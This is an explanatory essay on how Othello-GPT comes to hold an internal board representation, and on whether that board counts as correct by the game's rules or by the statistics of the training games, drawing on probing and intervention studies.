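# Game rules or training games: what makes a network's internal board representation correct or wrong

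## How a network trained only on moves comes to contain a board

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it only on lists of moves, with no boards, discs or rules in the data. They found that they could read the position on the board, square by square, from numbers the network computes while predicting a move. The numbers that allow this reading make up the network's internal board. The rule board is the position that the same moves produce under the official rules.

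The result started a debate about what such networks learn, at first over whether the internal board was real. If it is real, a further question is whether the network is wrong on the few squares where its board differs from the board given by the rules. Training compared the network's predicted moves with the moves in the games, but never compared the two boards.

### The game

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. To move, a player places a disc on an empty square so that it and another disc of the same colour enclose an unbroken line of the opponent's discs along a row, column or diagonal. Researchers usually call this flanking, while the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*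 uses "outflanking". The player must then flip every enclosed disc. A player who has a legal move must make one, and a player who has none forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move.

The federation's sample game shows that a list of moves leaves out the discs they flip. Black opens on C4, enclosing the white disc on D4 between C4 and the black disc on E4, so D4 turns black. White replies on C3, enclosing D4 diagonally between C3 and the white disc on E5, so D4 turns white again. The record of these moves is "C4, C3", which includes neither of D4's colour changes.

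It is easy to tell whether a square is occupied because, apart from the four in the centre, a square is occupied exactly when its name is in the move list. Its colour is harder to work out because it depends on what has happened along every line through the square. Forfeited turns add to the difficulty because, as Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics*, the move lists don't mark them, and the same colour moves twice in a row.

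### Learning to predict the next move

Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable squares an arbitrary index, so a game became a sequence of up to 60 indices. The indices don't indicate that C4 is next to C3. Their network is an eight-layer GPT-style transformer, the design behind current language models. For each move, each layer computes a vector of 512 numbers from the layer below, using information from that move and the earlier ones. These numbers, called activations, change with every new move, whereas the network's weights stay fixed after training. The network uses the last vector to compute the probability that each of the 60 squares is the next move.

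Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average cross-entropy loss over all moves. The loss for a single move is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the move actually played. After Black's C4, White has three legal replies, and in this example White picks one at random. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 60 squares has a loss of log 60, about 4.09. If it gives a quarter each to the three legal replies and one illegal one, the loss falls to log 4, about 1.39. If it gives a third to each legal reply, the loss falls to log 3, about 1.10. No network can do better on average, because nothing in the earlier moves predicts which reply White will pick.

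This formula has no term for legality or for the board. Putting probability on an illegal move raises the loss only because illegal moves do not appear in the games. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) scores networks on a scale where uniform guessing over all moves gets 0 and the lowest possible loss gets 1. Its network of the same design, trained on ordinary Othello, scores 0.995.

Li and colleagues trained their main network on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. A second network, trained on human championship games, predicted illegal moves more often. On games outside its training data, the main network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. This measure is lenient because it counts only the top prediction. When Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 whole games by sampling from its own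 probabilities, 885 were legal throughout.

The network might have achieved such a low error rate by memorising games. To test this, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every training game that began with it, and trained the network again. This removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was 0.02%. Some positions from the missing quarter also arise through other openings, but the move lists leading to them differ, and the network's input consists only of move lists.

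### Reading the board and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a finished network. It takes the activation vector at some layer after some move and predicts the contents of a square. Researchers get the labels by replaying the game under the official rules, so a probe's accuracy is by definition how often its predictions match the board those rules produce.

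Li and colleagues first tried linear probes, which can only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", these probes misread at least 20.4% of squares at every layer of the trained network. Always answering "empty" would misread 52.95%, but the same probes misread only 26.7% to 28.9% on a network with random weights, so training seemed to have added little. Li and colleagues then gave the probe a hidden layer, which lets it combine activations nonlinearly, and the errors fell to 1.7% at the trained network's seventh layer. On the random network, this kind of probe still misread about a quarter of the squares.

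A nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself when the network did not, a possibility that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises as a general caution. A strong enough classifier could recover the list of moves from the activations and work out the position. The random network partly answers this concern, because it also preserves information about the moves, yet the probe could recover little of the board from it. But a trained network might just lay out the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use, so the stronger evidence has to come from elsewhere.

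Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its internal board by deliberately changing its activations, a method called intervention. They stopped the network partway through its computation, picked one square, and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's reading for that square changed, for instance from white to black. Later layers tend to undo a single edit because they also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves, so the researchers repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth to the last. If the network uses the internal board, its predictions should then fit the edited position. To score this, they took the *N* most likely moves, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves missed. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, scored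 against the same altered boards.

A second set of 1,000 cases used positions that no legal game can reach, and the average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. This is the paper's most informative result because no training game contains such a position, so the network cannot have memorised what follows it.

### Mine, yours or empty

The linear probes had failed because of how the squares were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the weights published by Li and colleagues but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the standpoint of the player to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer.

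In the sample game, the disc on E4 stays black throughout the first two moves, but it is "mine" at the start, when Black is to move, "yours" after C4, when White is to move, and "mine" again after C3. The disc on D4 changes colour with each move but is "yours" all three times. If the network encodes "mine" versus "yours" along some direction in its activations, black discs lie at one end of that direction on Black's turns and at the other end on White's. A linear probe for colour has fixed weights, so it cannot tell black from white and can recover only whether the square is occupied. Someone who knew which squares were empty and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 74% of the time, since on average roughly 47% of squares are empty and half of the guesses on the other 53% would be correct. Nanda and colleagues measured 75% for linear probes with the old colour labels.

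| Probe | Labels | Errors, random weights | Errors, trained network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 26.7–28.9% | 20.4–23.1% | Li and colleagues |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 25.4–26.4% | 1.7–11.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 63.0–66.1% | 0.4–9.1% | Nanda and colleagues |

The ranges show variation across the network's layers. The two papers' random-weight figures are inconsistent, and an error rate of 63% is worse than always answering "empty", so the baseline from Li and colleagues is safer for comparison.

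The new labels also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a vector to the activations in the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for a square, with no step-by-step search. The network's predictions averaged 0.10 errors after a disc was flipped and 0.02 after one was erased, compared with about 2.7 without an edit.

Later studies have supported the correction. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own network and compared the two labellings. Accuracy was about 75% at every layer with the old labelling and up to 99.5% with the new one. Chawla and colleagues repeated the finding on variants of Othello with altered rules, and they count Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, among those who have reproduced the internal board in other architectures. In *Tensor Product Representation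 Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for structure shared among the squares and also obtained 99% accuracy with linear probes. Their interventions left almost no errors, even when they edited several squares at once.

A network does not always use the board that researchers can read from it. Hazineh and colleagues found that editing the board in the last two layers had no effect on the predicted moves, although probes are about as accurate there as anywhere. In a single-layer network, probes recovered about 90% of squares, but edits again failed to steer the predictions. In Othello-GPT itself, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move the correct legal moves often emerge at an earlier layer than the correct board, and that the probes become less accurate towards the end of the game. They suspect that the network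 computes legal moves in a simpler way once few squares are empty, though edits to the board still redirected the predictions in the second half of games.

Incorrect labels may also explain part of that drop. Nanda and colleagues decided whose discs were "mine" by whether the move number was odd or even. After a forfeited turn, this rule gives the wrong player, so every "mine" and "yours" label is swapped until another forfeit corrects them. Forfeits are most likely late in the game, when few moves remain. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by replaying each game to find out whose turn it is.

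With the network's weights unchanged, a linear probe recovered the board poorly under one set of labels and almost perfectly under another. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions". A probe's error rate depends on both what the network computes and what the researcher decided to call correct, so a disagreement with the rule board may come from either.

### One square: vehicle, content, correctness condition

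Philosophers who study representation distinguish between a representation's vehicle, its content and its correctness condition. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing. For the square E4, it is the value of the activations along the "mine or yours" direction for that square, at a given layer after a given move. The content is what the vehicle represents as being the case, presumably that E4 holds a disc belonging to the player to move. The correctness condition is how things must be for the representation to be accurate, which here means that E4 must in fact hold such a disc. The vehicle can be right or wrong only if it has a content, because without one it is just a number.

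The difficult part is explaining where the representation's content comes from. The probe's labels cannot supply it, because different researchers tried "black" and "mine" as labels for the same activations. Interventions are more informative because they show how the network uses those activations. When researchers reverse the value the probe reads for a disc, the predicted moves change as though the disc had changed owner. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes this as strong evidence that the network uses an internal stand-in for the board, which it describes as an "accurate-but-imperfect" model of the board state. Calling the model "imperfect" already assumes that it should match the board defined by the game's rules.

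That assumption is harmless for the 2022 network. Chawla and colleagues define a world model in this research as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. A program that followed the official rules generated the games, so the hidden state behind the move lists was the board as those rules determine it.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a story to argue for an internal board. Someone playing Othello keeps hearing calls that almost always name a legal next move, and later finds a grid of two kinds of seeds that shows the exact position. If one seed were out of place, the player could see the mistake by looking at the real board. But Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, with no real board to check its internal one against.

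Suppose a network has learned from games that the official rules do not fully describe. After some sequence of moves, the probe's reading for E4 is "mine". Under the rules the disc is "yours", and no relabelling removes the mismatch. The network predicts the moves that its training games would lead anyone to expect. Is the network wrong about E4?

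## Two standards of correctness and four ways they come apart

Whether the network is wrong about E4 depends on the standard of correctness. Its reading of E4 might have to match the board that the official rules produce, or it might only have to lead to the right predictions about games like those in the training set. The choice makes little practical difference for Othello-GPT, but the two standards can conflict for other networks, so both need exact definitions.

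### The rule board

Let *b*₀ be the starting position. Each later position comes from the one before it:

*b*ₜ = *U*(*b*ₜ₋₁, *m*ₜ)

Here *m*ₜ is the move at step *t*. The update function *U* places the disc, flips the discs it encloses and determines who moves next, allowing for forfeited turns. It depends only on the previous position and the new move, so how a game reached a position doesn't affect what happens afterwards. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* likewise treats Othello as a deterministic board-update process with a constraint on which moves are legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe such games as finite automata, machines with a finite set of states and exactly one next state for each state and legal move.

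Applying *U* move by move through the whole list gives the rule board. Under the rule standard, an internal board is correct when it agrees with the rule board. The training games don't affect this judgment, so it is the same for a given internal board whether its network trained on ten games or 20 million.

### Matching games that contain no boards

Training games contain moves but not boards, so an internal board can't be compared with the data directly. The data do show how often each move follows each history, where a history is the list of moves so far. *P*(*m* | *h*) is the probability that move *m* follows history *h* under the process that produced the games, such as a program or a population of players. Raw counts can't supply this probability, because almost every history longer than a dozen moves occurs only once among 20 million random games, and the single move that followed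 it would get probability 1.

For random play, *P* is simple. As *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes, a network trained on random legal moves learns a uniform distribution over them, so in a position with eight legal moves each should get a probability of 1/8. But *P* still depends on how the games were sampled. Li and colleagues write that they sampled uniformly from the leaves of the game tree, which are finished games. Taken literally, this would favour moves that leave many possible endings open. Cao and colleagues describe the same data as uniform random choice among legal moves. The two descriptions give the same rule boards but different values of *P*.

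A board on its own predicts nothing. The network's later layers turn it into move probabilities *Q*(*m* | *h*), so the statistical standard has to judge the board together with the use the network makes of it. The internal board is correct when the resulting *Q* matches *P*. The training loss already contains a measure of the mismatch, because the average loss after a history splits into two sums over the possible moves:

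average loss = −Σ *P* log *P* + Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*)

The −Σ *P* log *P* part of the loss comes from the unpredictability of the games, so no network can avoid it. The remainder, Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*), is zero only when *Q* equals *P*. After Black's C4 in the sample game, a network that gives a quarter of its probability to an illegal reply has a remainder of log 4 − log 3, or about 0.29. This is an error by the statistical standard, which does not depend on the rules of the game.

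### How far ahead the predictions must match

Two histories might lead to the same predictions about the next move but different ones about later moves. Histories are weakly equivalent if, under *P*, each possible next move has the same probability after one as after the other. They are strongly equivalent if the same is true of each continuation of any length, counting the end of the game as a possible continuation.

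The strong form comes from computational mechanics, a theory of how much of a process's past a predictor must remember. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) first group histories that have the same distribution over the next observation. They then split the groups by the next two observations, the next three, and so on. The groups left in the limit are the process's "causal states". They write that these states record "every difference (about the past) that makes a difference (to the future)", and they prove that no smaller set of states predicts as well as the full history.

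*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 0 and then 1 can tell that the random bit comes next. Another observer who sees 1 and then 0 can't tell whether this 0 was the random bit or the start of a new cycle. For both, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so their histories are weakly equivalent. But the bit after next is certain to be 0 after the first history, while after the second it is 1 with probability three quarters.

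Although training scores only the next move, it does so at every point of every game, so the weak form is not enough. The probability of a continuation is the product of the next-move probabilities along it, which means a network that is exactly right about the next move after every history is also right about every continuation. Vafa and colleagues prove the corresponding result for legality.

The result requires exactness, which the paper shows with a variant of Connect-4 in which play continues until all seven columns are full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program with no information about the board that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 suggests a valid move in over 99% of states.

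A predictor that keeps only a running state and discards the moves needs the strong form, because if it merges two histories whose later continuations differ, it can't tell them apart when the difference comes up. A transformer can look back over the entire move list at each turn, so in principle it could build a new board each time that is only good enough to predict the next move. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is much less obvious for transformers, and they tested it.

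Researchers trained a small transformer on a process in which every third bit depends on the two random bits before it. An ideal observer passes through 36 belief states, which are probability distributions over the process's hidden states. Many of the 36 lead to the same next-bit prediction. The distances between the network's internal states closely followed the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), while differences in next-bit predictions accounted for much less (R² = 0.31). The belief states showed up clearly only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers, so a probe on a single layer could have missed them.

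Evidence from larger models is less clear on this point. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that linear probes can read belief states from language models and that editing these states changes the predicted tokens. But the next-token prediction is a linear function of the belief state, so the edits may work only by changing the part of the belief state that determines that prediction.

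A "state" can also be defined in more than one way. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes a tradition in reinforcement learning that defines a state by what it predicts "rather than by a postulated latent". A rule board is a postulated latent state, since deriving it from the move lists requires the rules of Othello. Under the predictive definition, histories that predict the same future belong to the same class, and these classes depend only on *P*.

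### One row of Othello

A single row of six squares is enough to separate the weak form from the strong form, and both from the rule standard. Black is to move, and the row contains:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | white | black | X | black | empty |

X is a disc whose colour depends on the earlier moves. Black can play on square 1, enclosing the white disc on square 2 between squares 1 and 3. Black can't play on square 6, because the disc next to it is black. Both facts hold whether X is black or white, so a history that makes X black is weakly equivalent to one that makes X white.

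After Black plays on 1 and flips square 2, White wants to play on 6. If X is white, the move encloses the black disc on 5 and is legal. If X is black, there is no white disc at the far end of the line, so the move is illegal and the game is over. The two histories are therefore not strongly equivalent.

Now put a black disc on square 6 before Black moves. Square 1 is again the only legal move, and it fills the row.

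| Square 6 at the start | X | Moves that follow | Final count, Black–White |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | white | 1, 6 | 3–3 |
| empty | black | 1 | 5–0 |
| black | white | 1 | 5–1 |
| black | black | 1 | 6–0 |

When square 6 is filled, the colour of X affects only the final count, which no move list contains. The two histories are therefore strongly equivalent, but their rule boards differ.

This qualifies a remark in an appendix by Shai and colleagues. They reason that the belief states correspond to the Othello boards because every board determines the distribution of future moves. Each board does determine a distribution under random play, but two boards can determine the same one. With human players, one board can also correspond to several belief states, because earlier moves may reveal how strong a player is and so affect the odds of the next move.

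### Errors in the board and errors in the probabilities

A network can represent the board correctly and still predict the wrong probabilities. Suppose its internal board after C4 is perfect, but it gives the three legal replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, when each has a probability of one third under random play. Its remainder is about 0.07, and the error comes from how the later layers use the board.

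When square 6 is empty and X is white, a network that represents X as black and uses that representation will predict that the game ends after Black's move, but White always plays on 6. The network's board is wrong by either standard, and this error also makes its probabilities wrong.

When the network's probabilities are wrong, we can check whether it produces the same internal board for two histories that require different predictions. If it does, the later layers cannot predict correctly for both histories from that board, so the error is in the board. If the boards differ, the later layers had the information and the error is in how they used it.

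A wrong board can also leave the predictions intact. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took networks trained to predict moves and trained them further to output whole boards. Some of these boards had discs of the wrong colour but exactly the right set of legal moves. To describe such cases, they group boards only by their legal next moves, and call this the "next-token coarsening" of the game. For uniform random play, this is the weak form of equivalence, because the set of legal moves determines their probabilities. It isn't for players with preferences, because they may favour different moves on two boards that allow the same ones.

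### Omission

Suppose strong players often reach a certain position but choose one of its legal moves only once in every 1,000 games that reach it. The move's ideal probability is then 0.001, and a network that predicts this is correct about the games. Its internal board can also match the rule board on every square. The low probability reflects players' preferences, so it doesn't indicate an error in the board by either standard.

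A network can appear to make an error when someone infers legality from its probabilities. In their 2024 tests, Vafa and colleagues counted a move as accepted only if the network gave it a probability above 0.01, and by that threshold the network rejects the rare move. Under their formal definition, a network recovers a game if it gives a positive probability to every valid continuation and to no others. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) requires only "soundness", which means that every move the network outputs is valid, so a network that never outputs the rare move can still be sound. All these tests use the rules as their standard for moves, and none of them checks whether 0.001 is the right probability for the rare move.

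If players never choose a move, the games can't show that it is legal. Users of the forum LessWrong discussed this in 2023 under a post about the Othello-GPT paper, *large language models learn to represent the world*. gjm, who wrote the post, had asked why the network trained on championship games predicted illegal moves so much more often than the one trained on synthetic games. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. Another user, Vaniver, suggested that several rule sets might be compatible with expert play. gjm agreed that no number of top-level games could rule out a rule set that adds one ban to the official rules, on a particular stupid move in one position.

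Another commenter gave an example from chess. A pawn that reaches the last rank may become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, but strong players nearly always choose a queen. An observer would need far more than 1,000 grandmaster games to establish the other options, and to establish that promotion is compulsory and that a pawn can't become a king. gjm replied that Othello's rules are simple enough for a person to infer correctly from a fairly small number of games. The commenter doubted that small children who had played few board games could do this, since "countless rule sets" would still fit what they saw. gjm conceded that this might be right.

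gjm had a more specific objection to Vaniver's suggestion. A network that had learned excessively strict rules would avoid some legal moves, but it would have no reason to predict illegal ones. gjm came to think that the championship network had simply seen too few games, and put the difference in size at a factor of 14. The numbers that Li and colleagues give make it nearly 180, with about 112,000 championship games for training against 20 million random ones. This supports gjm's explanation of the 5.17%, although nobody in the exchange had trained a network on a random set of the smaller size.

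The commenter who raised the chess example also suggested that a transformer can learn the rules perfectly and still choose an illegal move. It has to rebuild the position from the move list at every turn, much like someone playing blindfold. If it makes a mistake, it may choose a move that is legal on its internal board but illegal on the real one. An illegal prediction is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the wrong rules.

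Vaniver's general point still holds, but it concerns the legality of moves more than the state of the board. Banning a move that nobody plays leaves *U* unchanged, so the modified and official rules produce the same board for every game in the data. Missing games affect the board only when they would have shown how discs flip.

Training data can also omit whole parts of the game. Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four opening moves, which left *P* undefined for a quarter of the game tree. Nothing in that quarter is correct or incorrect by the statistical standard, though the rule standard still applies. One could use the frequencies from other histories that reach the same position, but identifying those histories requires applying the rules.

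### A false rule in the data

Suppose a fault in the program that generates the games stops it from flipping discs along diagonals running in the direction from A1 to H8. It still accepts any move that encloses a line of opposing discs on the program's own board. Under the official rules, White's reply on C3 in the sample game turns D4 white along such a diagonal, but in the faulty program D4 stays black.

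Black's legal moves differ between the two boards. On the rule board, Black can play C2, D3, E6 or F5. On the program's board, D3 encloses nothing, while B2 and F6 each enclose a white disc against the black one on D4. The training games therefore continue with B2, C2, E6, F5 or F6, each a fifth of the time.

After these moves, a well-trained network would probably represent D4 as "mine", meaning Black's, since Black is to move. This is wrong by the rule standard, because D4 holds a white disc, but correct by the statistical standard. A network that predicted from the official board would do badly. It would give no probability to B2 or F6, which together make up two fifths of the continuations, and would give a probability of one quarter to D3, which never occurs.

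The statistical standard doesn't strictly require agreement with the program's board. A network could in principle represent D4 as "yours" and compensate in later layers. But in longer games, two histories may lead to the same rule board and to different boards in the faulty program, depending on which flips lay along the neglected diagonals. If those histories require different predictions, a network that kept only the rule board would get at least one of them wrong.

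The comparison is more complicated when the training data mix good and bad games. Suppose half the games come from the faulty program and half from a correct one, and both choose uniformly among the moves they accept. After C4 and C3, the two programs are equally likely, so the best predictor gives a probability of 1/2 to a white disc on D4 and 1/2 to a black one. This is a belief state in Shai and colleagues' sense. The game must come from the correct program if Black then plays D3, and from the faulty one if Black plays B2 or F6. C2 has a probability of 1/4 in the correct program and 1/5 in the faulty one, so it shifts the odds to 5 to 4 in favour of a white disc on D4.

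*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) states that, in general, optimal prediction requires beliefs about the hidden states behind the data. By the statistical standard, then, the evenly divided state is correct, and a network that represents D4 as certainly white is wrong, even though D4 is white under the official rules. The rule standard has no category for a square that is half one colour and half the other, so researchers who use it compare the probe's more probable colour with the rule board.

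### Coinciding cues

A training set might exclude every game in which a player forfeited a turn. Black then makes all the odd-numbered moves and White all the even-numbered ones, so a network could compute the colour of each new disc from whether the move number is odd or even. It would be right every time in these games without checking whether a player has a legal move.

If White has no legal move after move 41, Black also makes move 42, but this network treats the new disc as white and flips black discs around it. By the rule standard, its internal board is correct up to move 41 and wrong afterwards. The standard applies to each board separately, so until the forfeit occurs, it doesn't distinguish this network from one that tracks turns properly.

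Under the statistical standard, the verdict depends on which process counts as the source of the games. If the source includes the filtering, histories with a forfeit have zero probability, so *P* is undefined after them and the network has made no error. If the source is ordinary Othello play and the filtering came later, those histories have a nonzero probability and the odd-or-even cue fails. The loss on the training games is the same either way. Where the process begins and ends is not defined in the statistical standard. This seems a more serious gap than the missing opening, because two reasonable descriptions of the same training set lead to opposite verdicts.

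A cue can coincide with the rule board in this way only if the training games leave out all or nearly all of the cases where the two differ. That omission doesn't determine whether a network relies on the cue. Two networks could train on the same filtered games, reach the same loss, and differ only in their boards after a forfeit.

### Idle distinctions

In the row with square 6 filled, the rule board has a definite colour for X, but the games provide no evidence of it. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) makes the general point that no new observation can help to distinguish two predictively equivalent pasts. A network that reads X as black when the moves made it white is wrong by the rule standard. Both readings are equally good by the statistical standard, and so is an internal board with no reading for X.

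Even an infinite supply of games couldn't settle an idle distinction. By contrast, the rule sets in the forum exchange differed over moves that players avoid, so games from less careful players could separate them. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many different generators can produce exactly the same process. In Othello, for example, swapping the two colours throughout, so that White moves first from the opposite starting position, leaves every move list the same. The swap doesn't affect labels such as "mine" and "yours", but no network trained on move lists alone could learn that the first player's discs are black.

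Idle discs are common at the end of a game. When one square is empty, only discs on the lines through it can affect whether a player may move there. Those lines contain at most 25 other squares, so the colours of at least 38 of the 63 discs no longer affect which moves are legal. This may contribute to the late drop in probe accuracy that Nanda and colleagues reported, since representing those colours accurately does little to reduce the training loss at that stage.

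Whether a distinction is idle depends on the set of games and on what the network has to predict. Under random play, a disc matters only through its effect on which moves are legal. Championship players try to finish with more discs, so a disc's colour might influence their choice between two legal moves even if it never affects legality. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict moves and trained them on a further task, "Majority Tiles", in which the network outputs whether the board holds more black or more white discs. Every disc's colour then counts towards the answer, and on an evenly balanced board, misreading a single disc is enough to make the answer wrong.

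## What experiments show when training games and rules diverge

Researchers could deliberately build any of these divergences into training games, but most of the evidence comes from experiments with a different aim. These experiments usually test how well a network follows the rules, so researchers score its board or its moves by the rule standard. Some of the results look different by the statistical standard.

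### Championship games and random games

The Othello-GPT network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games ranked an illegal move first far more often than the one trained on random games (5.17% against 0.01%). Omissions from the championship games are one possible reason. The championship network's internal board was also less accurate. With the old colour labels, a nonlinear probe misread 9.4% of squares at its best layer, compared with 1.7% for the random-game network. The error was about 25% for a network with random weights, so the championship network does represent much of the board.

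But the championship set was also far smaller. The paper reports no network trained on an equally small set of random games, so its results don't separate the effect of missing moves from the effect of too few examples.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem in the test without one of the four opening moves by keeping the training set at 20 million games, and the error rate barely rose. But the omission was mild, because the four openings are reflections or rotations of one another, so every position in the missing quarter has a counterpart in the rest of the game tree. The network receives moves as arbitrary indices and can't exploit the symmetry directly, but the remaining games still show discs flipping along every line of the board. Strong players leave out whole types of position, so the good result on the missing quarter can't be extended to networks trained on their games.

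### Two histories that reach the same board

Under the official rules, two histories that reach the same position allow exactly the same continuations. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues tested whether this holds for the two networks published by Li and colleagues. They simulated 1,000 random games, chose boards that at least two of the games had reached, and took two histories for each board. The network generated 30 continuations from the first history, using only moves to which it gave a probability above 0.01. They then checked whether each of those moves also had a probability above 0.01 after the second history, and the pair failed if any move did not.

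A companion test used pairs of different boards. For each pair, the researchers compared the continuations that are legal from only one board with those that the network accepted from only one. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes.

In another test, the researchers had a fixed chance at each move of replacing the network's choice with a random legal move, called a detour. They counted the games that stayed legal to the end.

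| Measure | Championship network | Random-game network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction illegal | 5.17% | 0.01% | Li and colleagues |
| Squares misread, nonlinear probe, best layer | 9.4% | 1.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Same board, same continuations | 0.00 | 0.98 | Vafa and colleagues |
| Different boards, precision | 0.65 | 0.99 | Vafa and colleagues |
| Different boards, recall | 0.27 | 1.00 | Vafa and colleagues |
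| Games legal throughout, 1% chance of detour | 66% | 99% | Vafa and colleagues |
| Games legal throughout, 10% chance of detour | 5% | 97% | Vafa and colleagues |

Without detours, all of the championship network's games were legal, probably because its most likely moves keep to heavily played lines. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, a third of its games became illegal. About 45% of 60-move games contain at least one detour at that rate, so roughly three quarters of the games with a detour became illegal. Using the network's lowest-probability legal move as the detour gave similar results.

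These are clear failures by the rule standard, but the score of zero is harder to interpret by the statistical standard. In human games, earlier moves can reveal how strong a player is, so the best possible predictor might give the same move a probability of 0.012 after one history and 0.008 after another that reaches the same board. That pair would fail the test even though both probabilities were correct, and with 30 continuations per pair, such small differences have many chances to cause a failure. A fair benchmark would be the score of an ideal predictor of championship play, but nobody knows what probabilities that predictor would assign.

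The test boards also came from random games, and detours lead to positions that tournament players hardly ever reach. The statistical standard applies only where a history has some probability of occurring. Because people blunder, many of these histories have a small probability, so illegal predictions after them are errors by both standards. These errors add very little to the training loss because the positions are so rare in the data.

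### Boards that allow the same moves

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues tested which boards a network treats as alike. They assigned every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained a move-predicting network a little further on 100 labelled examples. They then checked which labels it gave to new histories, and repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. If the network generalises by board, two histories that reach the same board should get the same label, and two that reach different boards should agree no more often than chance. They scored each property, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative network.

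The transformer pretrained on moves scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for keeping different boards apart. A transformer without that pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pretraining on moves lowered the score for different boards in all five architectures tested and raised the score for the same board in four. So it made the networks group more move histories together, including histories that lead to different boards.

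Vafa and colleagues then divided the pairs of different boards by whether both boards allow the same next moves. All the networks treated boards with the same legal moves as more alike than boards with different legal moves, and each difference was statistically significant. This fits another result from the study, in which networks trained to output whole boards produced some with the wrong colours but the right legal moves.

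Few of the distinctions in this test can have been idle, so the result is weak evidence about idle distinctions. The histories were openings of at most ten moves, with some 50 moves still to play. Two boards that allow the same moves at that point will usually allow different ones later, so an internal board that merged them would be wrong by the statistical standard as well. The networks probably hadn't lost the difference, either. Four of the five architectures keep a running state and discard the moves. If that state had merged the boards, these networks should have predicted illegal moves later in the game, but over 99% of their top predictions were legal.

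The scores more likely reflect what a network learns easily from 100 examples. With 500 examples, the transformer's score for keeping different boards apart rose to 0.85, while its score for the same board fell to 0.58. On Majority Tiles, the task of saying which colour has more discs, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that hadn't. The first transformer's activations must therefore have carried a good deal of information about colour. To find out how networks treat distinctions that make no difference, someone would have to run the labelling test on late positions, where the colours of many discs no longer matter.

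### A board built from local rules

A program that follows the rules keeps a board and updates it after each move. A transformer can't easily do this. Its completed board after move 20 exists only in the later layers, but the computation for move 21 starts in the first layer, and each layer can use only what lower layers computed for earlier moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers and must handle up to 59 moves, so it has to work out the disc colours without updating the board one move at a time.

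Part of that route seems to consist of many small rules, each concerning a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes one that earlier researchers found in a single neuron in an early layer. If the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron pushes the internal board towards "yours" on B4, C4 and D4. This is often right, because a move on A4 can flip discs along the row. But the rule checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied. If the move flipped discs only in column A, and B4 and C4 still belong to the player to move, the rule pushes both squares towards the wrong owner, and other parts of the network have to correct the error.

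In the 2025 study, researchers searched automatically for rule-like neurons. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained over 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced such neurons with the trees' outputs, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but removing the neurons sharply reduced its accuracy.

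They also picked out neurons that respond when one particular line makes a move legal, such as a diagonal ending at H3, and switched them off. This lowered the move's probability by an average of 5.7 percentage points when that line made it legal, and by 3.1 points when a different line did. The difference supports the trees' descriptions, but the effect is modest, and more than half of the neurons in the layer don't fit a small tree well. The neurons that do fit are most common in the layers that work out legal moves. There is weaker evidence that local rules also produce the colours on the board, which earlier layers compute.

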